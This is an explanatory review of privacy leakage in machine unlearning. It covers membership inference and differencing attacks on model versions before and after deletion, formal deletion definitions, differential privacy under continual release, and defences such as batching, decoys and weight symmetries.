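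Most of the exposure in these networks existed before any deletion, since an attacker using the original model alone was right 69% to 84% of the time. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the deletion itself. On CIFAR-10, retraining ResNet18 without 5% of the data lowered its accuracy on new photographs from 81% to 67%, a larger drop than such a small cut would normally cause. Random variation in training may explain part of this. Two networks trained on the same data would probably also agree about memorised photographs and disagree about others, but Xue and colleagues do not report that comparison. Releasing a second version would still have exposed people, but any retraining might have done the same.

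### Why simpler models leaked less

Chen and colleagues had already tested their attack on retained records, using four simple models trained on Insta-NY. They deleted one record, retrained, and tried to distinguish retained records from records that neither version was trained on. Comparing the two versions worked better than the usual attack on the original model, but the AUC stayed below 0.6 for every model. They explained that because retained records are in both versions' training data, deleting someone else's record barely changes the models' outputs for them.

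Stable predictions help an attacker only if the predictions for unseen records are less stable. When logistic regression loses one record among thousands, its predictions for everyone else barely move, whether or not their data is in the model. Xue and colleagues deleted more than a thousand photographs and used networks that classified every training photograph correctly but misclassified up to a third of new ones. Either difference could explain the gap between the two studies' results. The studies also used different measures, so their scores are not directly comparable.

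Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, give some evidence that memorisation matters more than the number of deletions. Their attack sorts records into three groups: deleted, retained and never used in training. It was only slightly less accurate when they deleted 0.1% or 0.5% of the data than when they deleted more. Its overall score on CIFAR-10 was 53.4% when both versions of a network had memorised a lot, but 37.5% when neither had memorised much, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. They did not test a deletion as small as Chen and colleagues' single deletion.

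Fu and colleagues also found a weakness in scoring records by the change in confidence alone. A photograph that gets 10% confidence from both versions has changed as little as one that gets 99% from both, but only the second looks memorised. Their attack therefore uses both the difference between the two probabilities and their sum, which is 0.2 for the first photograph and 1.98 for the second. The change alone probably worked for Xue and colleagues because retraining altered their networks' predictions for so many unseen photographs.

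The three-way attack also worked on Pythia-70m, a small language model that Fu and colleagues had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. After they deleted 2% of the sentences and retrained the model, the score for retained sentences was 74%. This model had also memorised its data heavily, with 99% accuracy on its training sentences and 46% on new ones.

### The privacy onion effect

A deletion can also make a retained record easier to identify from the new model alone. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs and measured how often membership inference was correct for each photograph. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed photographs, many of them unusual or wrongly labelled, and repeated the experiment on the other 45,000.

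Carlini and colleagues set the attack to give one false alarm for every 10,000 photographs outside the training data. At first it found 1.5% of the training photographs, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would remain. After they removed the most exposed photographs, the attack found 0.6% of the remaining 45,000, or about 60 in every 10,000 instead of the 10 expected if the removal had not affected them. They compare this to an onion, where removing one layer exposes the next.

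The researchers tested several explanations. The smaller dataset was not the cause, since removing 5,000 random photographs, or the 5,000 least exposed ones, made almost no difference. Adding 5,000 unusual pictures from another collection, with random labels, left the retained photographs as exposed as before, so the removals had not just freed up capacity for the networks to memorise other photographs.

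The best-supported explanation is that it is harder to tell whether an unusual record was in the training data when the data contains others like it. Suppose the training data contains four photographs of frogs on snow. A network that trained on three of them will probably recognise the fourth, so its confidence reveals little about whether the fourth was in the data. If the other three are deleted, only a network that trained on the fourth will be confident about it.

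A few removals can account for much of the rise in a photograph's exposure. Carlini and colleagues picked the ten photographs whose exposure had risen most, leaving out any with duplicates. Removing all 5,000 photographs had raised the attack's accuracy on these ten from 71% to 90%. Removing only the 25 most influential photographs for each one raised it to 82%. The same procedure raised accuracy only from 67% to 71% for ten randomly chosen photographs, and from 51% to 57% for ten that had been almost perfectly hidden.

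Fu and colleagues report that random deletions expose retained records too. After they deleted 2% of CIFAR-10's training photographs and retrained, a standard membership inference attack recognised more than 90% of the retained ones, up from 80%. These percentages don't account for false alarms, so an attack that called every photograph a member would score 100%. The rise may also reflect a difference between training runs rather than the deletion, because they averaged only three runs, and Carlini and colleagues found no such effect in a far larger experiment that removed 10% at random. When Fu and colleagues limited false alarms to 5%, their own attack, which uses the model from both before and after the deletion, found 44% of retained photographs in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 13% in another, CINIC-10.

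People who know they are at high risk may be the most likely to ask for deletion, and the onion effect came from removing the most exposed records. A test that finds someone safe today may therefore be out of date after a few others leave. Carlini and colleagues also suggest an attack they call adversarial unlearning, in which the attacker chooses which records to have deleted in order to expose a particular person. The attacker would first have to work out which records were hiding the target, then control those records or persuade their owners to leave. In the experiments, identifying such records took the same enormous set of trained models.

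## Which guarantees and release practices stop differencing

Several of the attacks described so far worked after full retraining, which counts as correct deletion under the usual definition. A definition that full retraining satisfies therefore cannot rule out differencing. Researchers have proposed stricter definitions, but most of them forbid even simple releases, such as an exact total.

### Definitions that full retraining satisfies

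Ginart and colleagues called a deletion correct if the resulting model has the same distribution as a retrained one. Guo, Sekhari, Gupta and others relaxed this to require only that the two distributions be close. Their guarantees resemble differential privacy in having an ε and a δ, but they compare the unlearned model with a retrained model, not with the original. If a firm publishes its exact payroll total and recalculates it after someone leaves, the new total achieves the best possible ε, 0, but anyone with both totals can still learn the leaver's salary.

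*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta et al., 2021) gives a version that also covers deletion requests that depend on earlier releases. For example, security researchers might publish an attack that identifies one group in the training data, and many members of that group might then ask for their data to be deleted.

Other definitions concern the provider's memory. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, point out that erasing a file can leave traces. For example, if a server stores files side by side, the gap can show how large the missing file was. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, treat deletion as a separate goal from privacy. Any storage method that does not reveal the order of the server's operations satisfies their definition.

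Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) developed a broader definition called deletion-as-control in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*. A provider may use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, the provider's memory may depend on her data only through the effects she has already had on other people. For example, if Bob copied a post Alice made on a public bulletin board, his copy can stay.

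A provider can delete a person's record and leave its stored state unchanged if it could plausibly have reached the same state without that record. Suppose a hospital stores a noisy count of patients with an illness. The true count was 301, including Alice, and the hospital added noise of 2 and stored 303. Without Alice, the true count would have been 300, and noise of 3 would also have given 303. At ε = 0.5, noise of 2 is only about 1.65 times as likely as noise of 3, so the stored count is also plausible without her. The hospital can therefore delete her record and keep the count at 303.

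A developer can train a model once with differential privacy, delete the dataset and ignore later deletion requests. Cohen, Smith and colleagues prove that this meets their definition, and it leaves an attacker no second version to compare with the first. But full retraining meets the definition too, as Cohen and colleagues observe, so a developer can comply and still allow differencing.

Ignoring deletion requests has two weaknesses. First, it may be illegal. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* calls doing nothing a "potentially illegal standard", and European regulators judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. Second, the privacy guarantee weakens for groups. An ε of 0.5 for one person becomes 25 for 50 people together, which is almost no limit. If 50 members of a small community ask for deletion, the model may still reflect what they had in common.

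### Definitions that forbid exact totals

Garg and colleagues start from the idea that deletion should "leave no trace". They compare a world where Alice gives her data to the provider and later has it deleted with one where she never contacts the provider. The provider's memory, together with everything other people saw from beginning to end, must have nearly the same distribution in both worlds.

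This rules out differencing because what other people saw includes the releases from before the deletion. It also rules out publishing exact totals, since the firm's payroll total is 412,000 with the leaver and 361,000 without. A public bulletin board cannot comply either, because people read Alice's posts before she removed them. The provider cannot pass her data to anyone, though the researchers describe a variant for providers who share data and make reasonable efforts to forward deletion requests.

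Gao and colleagues relaxed the definition so that people may learn that a deletion has happened. Under the weaker definition, if Alice contributes two records and deletes one, nobody else should be able to tell which. They proved that this definition still stops their own attacks and that a provider can meet it with differential privacy. Publishing exact totals still violates it, because if Alice's two records were payments of 300 and 500, a fall of 500 in the total would show that she had deleted the larger one.

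Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, found that a deleted person's data can leak even if the attacker never sees the original release. Suppose a publisher releases the sum of three people's numbers. If the sum is negative, the people with negative numbers leave; otherwise, everyone else leaves. If the numbers are −2, −1 and 2, the sum is −1, the first two people leave, and the new sum is 2. If the middle number is 1 instead, the sum is 1, the last two people leave, and the new sum is −2. Someone who sees only the second sum but knows how people react can tell whether the middle number was −1 or 1, even though the person with that number has left in both cases.

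They also warn that methods that save partial calculations to speed up later deletions can carry information about a deleted person into many future releases. Their own definition forbids such hidden storage by requiring each model released after a deletion to look like one that could not have depended on the deleted record. They show that a method can meet this requirement under adaptive requests only if it also protects the records still in the data, which again rules out releasing exact sums.

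Chourasia and Shah deliberately exclude attacks that compare releases from before and after a deletion. They argue that the right to be forgotten does not cover these attacks, because the attacks use information published before the deletion request. That may be a fair reading of the law, but a patient whose diagnosis leaks this way is still harmed.

| Definition | Does full retraining satisfy it? | Can a publisher release exact totals? |
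|---|---|---|
| Same or nearly the same as retraining (Ginart, Guo, Sekhari, Gupta) | Yes | Yes |
| Godin and Lamontagne | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion-as-control | Yes | Yes |
| Garg and colleagues | No | No |
| Gao and colleagues | No | No |
| Chourasia and Shah | No | No |

### Adding up the privacy budget

Chourasia and Shah's definition has a further gap because it applies to each release separately. The two random bit strings in Cohen and colleagues' example would each pass any such test, even one for differential privacy with ε = 0, but together they reveal a record. The first string works like an encryption key and the second like a message encrypted with it. A guarantee against differencing therefore has to apply to the whole sequence of releases.

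Differential privacy can cover a sequence of releases because their privacy budgets add, a rule that Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) use in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*. Twenty releases at 0.5 each give a total of 10. One person's record can then change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 22,000, compared with 1.65 for a single release. An attacker who starts with even odds that someone is in the data could end up 99.995% sure, compared with at most 62% after one release.

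To keep the total at 0.5, the publisher has to give each of the 20 releases an ε of 0.025. The noise on a count then averages 40 instead of 2. If the publisher allows a small failure probability δ and uses a suitable kind of noise, the amount needed grows only with the square root of the number of releases, so 20 releases need about 4.5 times as much noise as one.

A person's total includes only the releases that used their record. If Alice leaves after the twelfth of the 20 releases and the publisher calculates the rest without her, her total stops at 6. Deletion still helps her, and the guarantee already protects her against anyone who compares the twelfth release with the thirteenth.

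A privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Dwork and colleagues describe a website where people check whether they have swine flu. Most visitors use it once, so the publisher can protect each visit separately. But people use a search engine thousands of times, and protecting each search separately would not hide their habits. A model trained on many documents by the same person has the same problem, so the privacy budget has to cover all of them together.

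### Counting in blocks

Dividing the budget equally among all the releases wastes much of it. Suppose a hospital publishes a running total of flu cases every day for 1,024 days. A case on the first day affects all 1,024 totals, so each total gets only 1/1,024 of the budget. With a total ε of 0.5, the noise in each total has an average size of about 2,000 cases.

Dwork and colleagues found a much better way, now usually called the tree method. In its simplest form, the hospital divides the days into blocks of one day, two days, four days and so on up to 1,024, and adds noise once to the number of cases in each block. To publish a running total, it adds up the noisy counts for a few blocks that cover the period. The total after seven days is the block for days 1 to 4, plus the block for days 5 and 6, plus day 7.

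Each case falls into one block of each of the 11 lengths, so the hospital divides its budget by 11, which gives an average noise of 22 per block. Each running total before the last day needs at most ten blocks, and their errors partly cancel, so the published figure is typically off by less than 100. The version in the 2010 paper arranges the noise slightly differently, which also protects people if an intruder or a court obtains the program's memory.

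To handle deletions, the hospital could run a second set of blocks for departures and subtract its total from the first set's. Since each person can appear in both sets, each set gets half the privacy budget, and the typical error nearly triples.

Dwork and colleagues proved that the error must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of releases, which is slow enough for many uses. *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* (2024) notes that most academic work studies a single release, while most industrial systems collect and combine people's data repeatedly, often daily.

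### When repetition costs much more

Counts are unusually easy to publish repeatedly under differential privacy. In *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2021) studied a problem that sounds almost as simple. A health agency records which of many conditions each new patient has, and after every patient it publishes the number of cases of the most common condition. If the agency published this number only once, an error of about 1/ε would be enough to protect privacy.

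Someone who can add records and repeatedly ask for the largest count can learn the other counts too. Suppose there are 40 cases of asthma, 25 of diabetes and 30 of flu, so the agency publishes the largest count, 40. Someone then submits 100 invented patients who have only diabetes. The largest count becomes 125, so there were 25 real cases of diabetes. After they add 200 invented flu patients, the largest count is 230, so there were 30 real cases of flu. Protecting the sequence of answers is therefore about as hard as protecting the counts of all the conditions at once.

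Jain and colleagues proved that, with enough conditions, the error must be larger than for a single release by a factor of roughly the cube root of the number of patients. With a million patients, at least 10,000 conditions, ε = 1 and a small δ, the error rises from about 1 to about 100, ignoring slowly growing factors. An error of 100 hardly affects the count for a condition with 50,000 cases, but it is larger than the whole count for one with 60. *Differentially Private Continual Release with Relative Error* (2026) extends the proof to cases where answers may also be off by a fixed percentage.

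A simple method comes close to this limit. The agency recalculates the figure after every 100 patients and repeats the old answer in between, so the answer is out of date by at most 100 cases. A million patients require 10,000 recalculations, and the noise grows with the square root of that number, which is also 100. Recalculating more often would keep the figures more current but add noise.

Developers can also train models under continual release. Cohen, Smith and colleagues combine existing methods for this with their definition, so a developer can update a model as new people join without changing it when someone leaves. Accuracy does not depend on how many people leave, because their records have already had their effect. But the model has to learn from noisy data from the start, and the small language model that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained with differential privacy lost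 about half its accuracy.

### Protecting only the people who stay

Cohen and colleagues proposed a weaker guarantee in 2026, which they call undeleted-safe. The later releases may expose the deleted records, but they must reveal nothing about the people who remain beyond what the first release and the deleted records already reveal. Formally, someone who has only the first release and the deleted values must be able to generate a sequence of later releases that looks like the real one. The strictest version also covers an attacker who chooses whose records to obtain and delete while watching the releases.

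The simplest method that qualifies adds noise only once. Suppose 300 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have an illness, and the hospital adds noise of 2 and publishes 302. It then lowers the published number by exactly one whenever a patient with the illness leaves, and keeps it the same when any other patient leaves. After 200 departures, the number is still exactly 2 too high, whereas the tree method would have added more noise to allow for the repeated releases.

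The patients who stay have the protection of a single release at the original ε, because anyone who knows the records of those who left could have done the later subtractions themselves. The patients who leave have no protection, because anyone who sees the figure fall from 302 to 301 on the day Alice leaves knows she has the illness.

An exact median does not qualify, since deleting a value can reveal the one next to it. A publisher can instead release noisy counts of the people in each range of values, subtract anyone who leaves from those counts, and estimate the median from them. Cohen and colleagues suggest the same approach for any result that depends only on a modest number of totals. Linear regression seems a natural candidate, since its weights depend only on the tables C and s. An ordinary neural network does not reduce to totals, so the method does not directly help with most current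 models.

One argument for exposing someone who deletes her data is that she should be free to make an informed choice to delete it despite the risk. Exposing her also improves accuracy, since the error does not grow with the number of deletions. And sometimes she has nothing to hide, as when she removes a post that everyone has already read.

But this approach makes requesting deletion more dangerous than staying in the data. Noise hid Alice's illness until she used a right that is supposed to protect her. A careful patient would never ask for deletion. If the hospital warned the other patients, it would have to explain a risk that depends on who has kept the earlier figure, which it cannot know.

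This trade-off seems reasonable for information that is already public or not very sensitive, but hard to defend for medical records. A hospital that wants to protect patients who leave too can use the tree method, or keep the noisy count unchanged until it can subtract several departures at once. Waiting loses little accuracy if only a few of its 1,000 patients have left.

### Batching and decoys

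Processing deletions in batches is the easiest step for most providers. In the experiments on classifiers and language models, batching weakened attacks but did not stop them, and people in the same batch can subtract their own records. Even larger batches are not safe. In tests for *WARP* that deleted about 1% of the training images at a time, an attacker with the model's parameters from before and after deletion still scored an AUC between 0.64 and 0.94, depending on the unlearning method.

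Legal deadlines limit how large a provider can make its batches. The law requires erasure without undue delay, typically within a month according to Chourasia and Shah, so a small clinic might have only one or two requests in each batch.

Batching helps more when a provider also uses differential privacy, because fewer releases share the privacy budget. If a hospital divides a yearly ε of 0.5 equally among 12 monthly counts, the noise on each count averages 24. With 365 daily counts, it would average 730. The protection comes from the differential privacy guarantee, so it doesn't depend on how many other people leave in the same month.

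A provider with few deletion requests could add decoys, deleting harmless records along with the sensitive one. Decoys work only if an attacker cannot tell them apart from the real request. If a hospital deletes one patient's record together with 500 blank test entries, anyone who compares the model versions will ignore the blanks. Records similar to the patient's make convincing decoys, but deleting them may expose others. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, unusual photographs became easier to identify after similar ones were removed.

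The largest real example involves LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, which developers have used to train image generators. In December 2023, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material, and the German non-profit behind the dataset withdrew it. According to LAION (2024), the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, leaves out 2,236 links that matched lists supplied by child protection organisations, along with about 65 million others.

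In this case, LAION wants people to compare the versions. Anyone who still has the old list can find the entries missing from the new one and delete them all, without learning which were illegal. LAION calls this safe because only about one in 29,000 of the removed links had matched the lists. That ratio applies to a removed link picked at random, so the argument assumes that nothing else distinguishes the illegal ones. The approach also requires a large dataset. LAION could remove 1% of its list with little loss, but a hospital with 1,000 patients has too few records to hide one deletion at that ratio.

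### Restricting outputs and withdrawing old versions

Showing only a model's final answer, without probabilities, stopped Chen and colleagues' attack almost completely, but this defence fails badly for some other models. Gao and colleagues, for example, attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar image in its training data. They used handwritten symbols from 30 languages, labelled by language.

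The attacker, who could see only the language that the classifier named for each symbol, sent a set of other symbols to both versions of the classifier and collected those whose label had changed. Apart from ties, these were the symbols that had been closest to the deleted one. The attacker then coloured each pixel black or white according to the majority of the collected symbols. This reconstructed 40 of 100 deleted symbols. The classifier named the right language for 35 of those 40 reconstructions, compared with one for a similar attack that did not use the deletion.

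Withdrawing the old version is more reliable, but it does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. LAION took down every copy of its dataset that it could find, but it could only urge users to delete or clean their own copies.

Models trained on the data are even harder to recall. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the Stanford researchers wanted distribution of image generators trained on LAION-5B to stop "where feasible". Runway removed one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face more than eight months after the Stanford report, but the copies that people had already downloaded still worked.

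Providers also need a rule for the old versions they keep. Engineers want to be able to return to an earlier model if a new one fails, but this restores the influence of every record deleted since. A provider could keep the previous version only until the new one has proved stable, limit who can open both, and repeat the later deletions on an old version before putting it back into service. It should also decide how long to keep logs of the model's answers, which an attacker could use. These measures give no mathematical guarantee, but they reduce the number of people who could carry out an attack.

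### Moving the weights without changing the predictions

A developer that has to publish the weights of both versions can try to make the difference between them less informative. *WARP* does this using symmetries, which are changes to a network's weights that leave its predictions the same. For example, if a small part of a network multiplies a positive input by 2 and then by 3, multiplying by 6 and then by 1 gives the same result. An attacker who compares the weights sees two large changes unrelated to anyone's data.

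The developer makes such moves at intervals during approximate unlearning, choosing ones that take the weights further from the original model and reduce the deleted records' gradients, which the attacker relies on. In the main version, the developer allows only moves that hardly affect the network's responses to retained images.

The researchers tested this with six unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 photographs. The first two columns of results are for an attacker who could query only the unlearned model, and the last is for one who had the weights of both versions. Each cell gives the attack's AUC without and then with the defence.

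| Unlearning method | Outputs, all deleted images | Outputs, the 1% most memorised | Weights of both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGP | 0.545, 0.516 | 0.649, 0.598 | 0.642, 0.614 |
| SCRUB | 0.543, 0.526 | 0.710, 0.610 | 0.700, 0.657 |
| PGU | 0.636, 0.631 | 0.910, 0.875 | 0.659, 0.533 |
| SalUn | 0.572, 0.565 | 0.910, 0.826 | 0.721, 0.705 |
| SF | 0.509, 0.506 | 0.518, 0.501 | 0.670, 0.629 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.725, 0.661 | 0.902, 0.865 | 0.938, 0.907 |

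The defence lowered every score, though mostly by modest amounts, and reduced the network's accuracy on new images by only about one percentage point at most. For the Bad Teacher method, an attacker who had both sets of weights and accepted a 1% false alarm rate found 35% of the deleted images without the defence and 28% with it.

*WARP* reports reducing the advantage of an attacker who has the weights by up to 92%, but its results do not support this figure. The largest improvement, from 0.659 to 0.533, removes about 79% of the attack's advantage over guessing.

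The results were clearer for reconstruction. In a test on 100 photographs from the ImageNet dataset, the defence made the reconstructed images much less like the originals. In the published examples, the reconstructions showed the right kind of object but not the actual photograph.

These tests do not include an attacker who compares the two versions' answers. Applying a symmetry changes the weights but not the predictions, so it gives no obvious protection against that comparison. The defence therefore suits a developer who worries mainly about someone subtracting one version's weights from the other's.

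### Checking that a deletion happened

Someone checking a deletion compares model versions just as an attacker would, so any measure that stops the attacker also hinders the check. Differential privacy quantifies this conflict. If a sequence of releases has a total ε of 0.5, nobody, including Alice, can reliably tell from the releases alone whether the hospital kept or removed her record. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, the releases could make her at most about 62% sure of either. A higher ε would raise that limit for both her and an attacker.

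The undeleted-safe approach avoids part of this problem. When the hospital subtracts the exact value of each person who leaves, Alice can check that the published total fell by her own value without revealing anything about those who stayed. The check works only because the method exposes her value, and other people leaving at the same time would obscure the result.

An auditor could instead add invented records to the training data, ask for their deletion and compare the model versions from before and after. Finding an invented record harms nobody, but the auditor would still need both versions, which also contain traces of real people's deletions. A dishonest provider might also recognise the test records and treat them differently.

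An auditor could learn more with access to the provider's own systems. The auditor could inspect the training files, the code and the record of each training run, and publish only whether the provider had followed its procedure. The provider would need to know where it has used each person's data, which Garg and colleagues consider essential for deletion in any case. Such checks are not easy for every method. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) criticises one scheme for deep networks because it includes no theoretical way to verify that the model has lost the deleted information.

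Comparing versions can show that the released model changed, but not that the provider erased the data. Garg and colleagues point out that proving deletion is impossible in general, because a dishonest provider can always keep a secret copy. The exceptions they mention depend on special conditions, such as a known limit on the provider's storage or the use of quantum computers. Keeping old versions available for verification would therefore preserve an attacker's best source of information while providing only inconclusive evidence of deletion.
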